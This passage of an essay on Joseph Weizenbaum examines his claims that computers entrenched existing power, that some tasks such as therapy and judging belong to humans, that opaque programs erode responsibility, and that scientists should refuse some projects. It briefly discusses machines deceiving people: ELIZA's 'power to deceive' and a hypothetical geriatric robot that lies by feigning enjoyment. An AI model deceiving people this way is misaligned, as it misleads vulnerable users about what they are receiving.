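The best support for Weizenbaum's conclusion comes from research on who gained from computers. In *Mythinformation in the high-tech era* (Winner, 1984), the political theorist Langdon Winner criticised enthusiasts who expected personal computers to spread information, and with it political power, to everybody. He thought large international companies, public bureaucracies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces would benefit most. He guessed that any computer revolution would have "a distinctly conservative character". He cited *Computers and Politics* (1982), in which James Danziger, Rob Kling and colleagues compared how several dozen American city governments used computers. They found powerful groups usually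 adapted the new methods to keep control, a pattern they called reinforcement politics.

This supports Weizenbaum's claim that computers solidified power where it already existed. It does not prove the more ambitious part of his argument, that the same groups would have lost power without computers. To test that, researchers would have to compare similar institutions with and without computers. Weizenbaum mentioned Japan and Germany, but only as further examples of countries where computers had protected institutions from change.

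The findings also fit a rival explanation. The Polish science fiction writer Stanisław Lem (1980), in *On Science, Pseudo-Science, and Some Science Fiction*, shared Weizenbaum's moral indignation but accused him of attacking the consequences of the problem instead of its causes. Weizenbaum had complained of an "imperialism of instrumental reason", the spread of reasoning about how best to achieve an end without examining the end itself. Lem thought this was closely connected with global power politics, and that only far-reaching structural reforms could change it, not appeals to the conscience of scientists.

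Lem's objection also applies to the passage about saved institutions, though he was not discussing it. If powerful people protect their position with whatever tools they have, they would have found another tool, and the computer does little to explain why the institutions survived. Weizenbaum could accept much of this, since he blamed the leaders of government and business for adopting computers uncritically, but he would still say that the computer made their task easier. A bank or an agency that could not process its own paperwork might have had to share the work, and some of the control, with other people. This is plausible, but his examples do not establish it.

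Sarasin objects that Weizenbaum wrote about "the computer" as if there were only one kind. In the first half of the 1970s, activists in the San Francisco Bay Area were already promoting small, cheap personal computers as a counterweight to the large machines of companies and governments. Sarasin considers Weizenbaum's book basically out of date by 1977, when the Apple II went on sale. This judgment seems too hasty where institutions are concerned, because Winner, writing seven years later with personal computers in mind, still expected the powerful to gain most.

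In 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that computers had protected institutions "at least temporarily", which allowed for later change. He knew that machines could transform a society. In the same chapter he described how the mechanical cotton picker reached the fields of the American South in about 1955, destroyed the livelihoods of black farm workers and drove them to the cities, with lasting effects on the civil rights movement. He also knew that a machine's effects can come late. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Richard Trevithick put one on rails in 1804. By 1985 Weizenbaum had dropped the qualification and said that the computer had been a conservative force "from the beginning".

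Whether computers have changed institutions since then depends partly on what counts as an institution. Stalder (1999), in *Computers as conservative technologies*, quoted Weizenbaum's passage and asked whether Walmart and amazon.com were really so different. Online shopping has hurt many individual companies, but if the institution is the giant retailer as such, Amazon has preserved it and Stalder has a point. On a definition that broad, however, hardly anything would count as change, so almost no evidence could count against Weizenbaum.

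The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* uses the passage in a discussion of ChatGPT and blames consumerism, militarism and corporatism for the direction computing took. It mentions that some of Weizenbaum's colleagues saw ELIZA and predicted that chatbots would provide cheap mental health care for everyone. The article does not apply the argument to any present-day institution, but a health service would be a suitable example. A service short of therapists could train more or investigate why so many people need therapy. If it buys chatbots instead, it is doing what Weizenbaum said the banks had done. But to show that patients had lost anything by this, a critic would need evidence that the service would otherwise have done something better.

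## Which tasks should not be given to machines

Weizenbaum also thought it was wrong to hand a patient over to a computer therapist at all, whatever a health service would otherwise have done with its money. He thought the same about handing a defendant in court over to a machine. In the introduction to his 1976 book he wrote that "there are some acts that ought to be attempted only by humans", however intelligent machines become. He gave several reasons, and today's AI systems have weakened some much more than others.

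### Judgment and calculation

The book's subtitle is *From Judgment to Calculation*. Calculating means reaching a result by following explicit rules, which a computer can do. Judging means weighing a matter using values, experience and context that nobody can fully reduce to rules. A magistrate calculates when looking up the fine for a parking offence, but judges when deciding whether a frightened witness is lying. *Judging Computation*, a blog post from a project on ELIZA's history, quotes Weizenbaum as writing that "judgment" is the wrong word for a decision reached by logic alone, because the process could have had only one outcome.

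Summaries of Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* often mention a contrast between deciding and choosing. The Social Science Research Council's summary describes deciding as a computational activity that people can ultimately program, and choosing as the capacity that makes us human. The contrast seems to come from a remark in Weizenbaum's last chapter that instrumental reason can make decisions, but that deciding is very different from choosing. The summaries emphasize the contrast more than he did.

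Weizenbaum took the idea of instrumental reason, reasoning about means without examining the end, from Horkheimer, not Mumford. Computers suit this kind of reasoning well, since they can search for the means once somebody has fixed the goal. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist who had helped create the AI chemistry program Dendral, complained in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* that Weizenbaum rejected instrumental reason in human affairs so completely that it was hard to discuss particular policies with him. Weizenbaum described his position more moderately in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his answer to McCarthy's review, *An Unreasonable Book*. He wrote that his main point, if he had just one, was that no single way of seeing the world is enough, whether it comes from computing, science, religion or politics.

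What Weizenbaum meant by judgment is less clear. In an admiring review, *Wisdom and Machines*, the political theorist Angus (1979) argued that Weizenbaum had concentrated on calculation and its defects and had not explained what judgment consists of. Weizenbaum emphasised how much human understanding depends on context, but Angus argued that a critic also has to step outside the contexts that tradition provides, and that Weizenbaum gave no basis for comparing contexts. Angus suggested that people exercise judgment when they bring out the relevant context of a specialised idea and weigh the idea against concerns that everyone shares.

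This complaint matters more now than it did in 1979. If judgment is whatever nobody can reduce to rules, then whenever a machine does a task well, a defender of Weizenbaum can say that the task never required judgment. AI systems in 2026 still run on arithmetic, but they learned from examples how to interpret an ambiguous sentence or comfort an unhappy user, and nobody wrote down the rules they follow. Weizenbaum's two terms therefore no longer separate what machines can do from what they can't.

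### What a machine has not lived through

Weizenbaum thought people understand each other largely because they have all grown up as human beings. A computer gets its knowledge of the world differently, so he expected its intelligence to remain "alien" to human intelligence in certain human affairs. McCarthy thought he was claiming that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum replied that he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer could attain in principle, and that it would be wrong to call something impossible just because nobody yet knew how to do it. In his 1972 article he had even guessed, much too optimistically, that doctors and chemists might be conversing with computers in ordinary language by the end of the decade.

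Lederberg thought this was the most persuasive part of the book. He agreed that compassion and judgment need the lifelong experience of having been human, or "in a word, of having shared love", and he thought we should expect the same experience from the people we trust for moral leadership. He considered most of the rest of the book a repetitive statement of personal faith.

The argument has turned out to be a poor prediction of what machines can do. AI systems have learned from a great deal of writing about love, illness and grief, and they can discuss these sensibly with people who are going through them. Second-hand experience evidently teaches more than Weizenbaum expected. People rely on it too, since a judge who has never been poor still has to sentence poor defendants. A machine has never lost a parent or been afraid of prison, but if its advice is as good as a person's, its lack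 of experience is a reason to refuse the advice only if something besides quality matters.

In a passage that Angus quotes, Weizenbaum wrote that the limits of computers are "ultimately statable only in terms of oughts", and that no question beginning with "can" will settle them. This is reasonable, because a machine's ability to do something does not show that anyone should let it. But he went on to say that people should keep tasks demanding wisdom for themselves, because "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise". This argument depends on what computers can do, and the word "now" limits it to the present. Someone who thought that engineers had since built a wise computer could accept this argument and still give the computer those tasks. Loeb writes that Weizenbaum doubted a computer could ever be wise, which may be why the qualification didn't trouble him.

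### Programs that nobody understands

In 1972 Weizenbaum made a different argument, one that does not depend on how closely a machine resembles a person. He began with programs he approved of. Dendral encoded more chemistry than many chemists with doctorates knew, and Mathlab more applied mathematics than many applied mathematicians knew. Both were based on explicit theories. Unless Mathlab has a bug, a user who disputes one of its results is disputing a piece of mathematics, which the user can check.

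Weizenbaum mentioned programs on which governments and armed forces relied, including the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the war games at the Pentagon. Teams of programmers had spent years patching these systems together, and most had left by the time the systems were used. He quoted Norbert Wiener, who had warned in 1960 that people might understand a machine's workings only long after it had finished its task, so their criticism would come too late.

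Weizenbaum concluded that officials were making decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly and nobody could safely change, because any substantial modification was likely to break the system. He thought this left nobody responsible for the decisions. He recalled that his father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". Weizenbaum could still read the text, imagine its author, infer the author's values and disagree, but he could not do this with the Pentagon's systems because they had, in effect, no authors.

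This argument has become stronger. A slide from the University of St Andrews lecture *What computers shouldn’t do* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person may know how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move. Deep Blue's programmers at least wrote its rules, whereas a large language model's engineers write the training procedure and its behaviour emerges from the data. The model can justify an answer on request, but the justification may not describe how it reached that answer. In *The Limits of Computation* (2023), the digital humanities scholar David Berry returns to Weizenbaum's book and to ELIZA to understand ChatGPT and similar systems.

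Lederberg thought people could validate a program by experience instead of understanding it. He believed that some problems were too complex for programs written out in detail, and that programs for these problems should be allowed to evolve. He agreed that nobody should trust them merely because their designers were clever, and thought people should treat each one as an experiment. This works well enough for a program that reads X-rays, because doctors can find out how often it is right. It works less well in court. A defendant can learn from the program's record how often it errs, but he can't use that record to argue that it has made a mistake about him.

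Weizenbaum also exaggerated when he wrote that no human is responsible for a machine's output. A legislature can hold a hospital or an army responsible for it whether or not anyone there understands the system. His claim that officials stop feeling responsible was better supported. The personnel manager he had described in 1965 could have ignored the computer's profile of an applicant, but never did.

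In *The Pentagon of Power*, Mumford accepted computers as long as clear-headed people made the final decisions. That safeguard looks inadequate because the policy makers Weizenbaum described formally made the final decisions but could not examine the reasons for what they were approving, so they only had the illusion of deciding. Weizenbaum cited Wiener, not Mumford, for the argument about incomprehensible programs.

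### Therapy and the courts

Weizenbaum's most radical claim was that replacing a person with a machine is wrong in some tasks, however well the machine performs. His most frequently argued example was psychotherapy. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) revives his question about psychiatrists who welcomed ELIZA: how must a therapist see his patient if he sees himself as "an information processor following rules"?

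McCarthy agreed that there are tasks computers should not do, but only because nobody should do them. He thought psychotherapy was sometimes worth doing, so he saw no objection to a machine that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, and asked what harm it does in the process. He feared that a patient treated by a machine would come to see himself as a mere object. If many people had such therapists, he thought, the resulting image of what it means to be human would do too much harm to human culture.

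He compared this to what happens to surgeons, who need some psychological distance to cut into living flesh. Many of them, he thought, eventually see everyone as an object, including themselves. Conceding that surgeons need this distance made it harder to apply his rule that a person is dehumanised whenever somebody treats him as less than a whole person. In a 1976 review, Bruce Buchanan objected that it is sometimes desirable to treat people as anonymous, for instance when they vote. Weizenbaum accepted that everybody has to take a clinical attitude to other people in many situations, so he needed to show that machine therapy does more damage than an ordinary clinical attitude. He feared that it does, but gave no evidence.

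Researchers could look for that evidence. Lederberg asked whether ELIZA's users were confused, or whether many of them found it useful while knowing that they were talking to themselves. He also asked whether anyone could show that such therapy worked and was worth the cost. He was sceptical, but he wanted these questions tested. He pointed out that patients must do most of the work of understanding themselves, and that a machine might help them in the same way as a book.

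Weizenbaum seems never to have answered this. Lederberg's passage on therapy is not in the version of the review that Lederberg (1976) sent to McCarthy in March. In an email that September, Weizenbaum (1976) withdrew his reply to the original version because Lederberg had revised it. He left his reply to McCarthy unchanged because McCarthy seemed not to want to revise anything.

According to Loeb, Weizenbaum wrote in 1977 that ELIZA only had the power to deceive and that no humane therapy should rest on that. This was a good argument against ELIZA, which could only turn the patient's words around, but it is weaker against a system that can explain a treatment, notice a contradiction or suggest that the user see a doctor. But people can become attached to software even when they know how it works. The New Republic reports that OpenAI's head of safety described having "a quite emotional, personal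 conversation" with ChatGPT about stress. Studies of patients would be needed to find out whether such conversations make people think less of themselves, as Weizenbaum feared.

His argument is better suited to the courts. By his account, McCarthy once asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and answered that there was nothing. Weizenbaum called the question obscene. He admitted that a computer might reach the correct verdict in some cases, but thought it would do so on a basis that no human being should accept. He did not explain this very well. A plausible explanation is that a patient mostly wants to get better and may not care how, while a defendant is entitled to more than an accurate result, because a court is a way for people to hold one another to account. A judge lives under the same laws as the defendant and can be asked to justify a sentence in public. Sentencing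 more consistently would not give a machine that standing.

Even so, a defendant who faces a prejudiced judge might reasonably prefer the machine. Weizenbaum met a similar objection in 1983, when he reviewed *The Fifth Generation*, by the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck, in The New York Review of Books. Their book, about Japanese plans for intelligent computers, mentioned English studies in which many people were more candid with a computer terminal than with a doctor, whom they found disapproving. Weizenbaum accepted that many patients preferred computers, but asked why nobody was trying to find out what was wrong with the doctors or their working conditions. That is the right question for the people who run hospitals and courts, but it does not help a defendant who faces a prejudiced judge next week.

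### Saying no

Weizenbaum gave two tests for deciding which projects scientists should refuse. They should reject projects that ought to disgust every civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and projects that clearly have irreversible side effects they cannot entirely foresee, such as automatic speech recognition. The education writer Downes quotes both tests and finds them weak. The first fails when civilised people disagree about what is disgusting, and the second would rule out most important inventions, including the printing press.

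Speech recognition shows how hard the second test is to apply. In his reply to McCarthy, Weizenbaum cited an August 1975 newspaper report that the National Security Agency was monitoring virtually all cable and telex traffic leaving the United States and sorting it by computer. He thought only technical limitations kept telephone calls out of the operation. Lederberg agreed the danger was real but added that the same machines might free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words. He did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations are dangerous. Both were right about what speech recognition could do, and Weizenbaum's test gives no way to weigh the harm of surveillance against the benefit to office workers.

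McCarthy was more worried about who would apply such tests. Weizenbaum had written that anyone with a firm sense of his own identity does not need to ask how to act. McCarthy found this menacing because he thought applying it to any particular case would require a priesthood. Weizenbaum was puzzled, since he had meant that people need no experts to tell them what is right. He also admitted, in a remark that Downes quotes, that his judgments had no moral force except on himself. This answers McCarthy's fear, but it leaves Weizenbaum with little to say to a colleague who has searched his conscience and decided to build the machine.

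Some critics objected mainly to Weizenbaum's tone. Benjamin Kuipers, then a young AI researcher at MIT, thought his book raised important concerns but obscured them with harsh and sometimes shrill accusations against the field. McCarthy attributed the book's positions to the "new left" and objected to ideas it shared with Mumford, Roszak and Ellul. Weizenbaum asked whether McCarthy had a logical calculus that proved all their ideas wrong.

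Mumford and Weizenbaum both believed that people can refuse to take part. Mumford ended *The Pentagon of Power* by telling readers that the gates of the technocratic prison would open as soon as they chose to walk out. But he was appealing to everyone who depends on the system's goods, while Weizenbaum usually appealed to programmers.

Weizenbaum came closer to Mumford's version in his 1983 review. Feigenbaum and McCorduck had imagined a "geriatric robot" that would bathe old people, wheel them into the sun and never tire of their stories. Weizenbaum objected that it would systematically lie to them by pretending to enjoy listening. He asked whether people would make a "Faustian bargain", giving up the right and responsibility to determine their own values in return for the things and entertainments they wanted. This is very similar to Mumford's magnificent bribe, though the review does not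 mention Mumford.

In an exchange of letters that December, Feigenbaum and McCorduck told Weizenbaum that the robot had been an obvious joke and offered to build him a program that could recognise one. Weizenbaum replied that even a machine invented as a joke could be built and would be, and that this one fitted naturally into the world described in the rest of their book. Companies now sell chatbots as companions, so he was right that machines would be built to listen to people, though he has not yet been proved right about machines that bathe them.

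In the same review, Weizenbaum gave the duty to refuse a more practical form by telling students to find out the end use of their work and not be misled by euphemisms. He warned that most of the companies that would hire graduates of AI laboratories were looking for faster and more reliable ways to kill people. In his 1986 essay *Not Without Us*, he told computer professionals that the arms race could not continue without their cooperation.

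That essay helps answer the excuse that Weizenbaum had called immoral in 1972, "if I don't do it, someone else will". The excuse is often true of a single engineer, whom an employer can replace, but it would be false if the whole profession refused. An individual engineer cannot count on everyone else refusing, however. Weizenbaum had already addressed that situation at the end of the 1972 article, where he wrote that the fundamental question is "what shall I be?" and not "what shall I do?" On this view, an engineer has reason to refuse to build a weapon even if someone else will build it.
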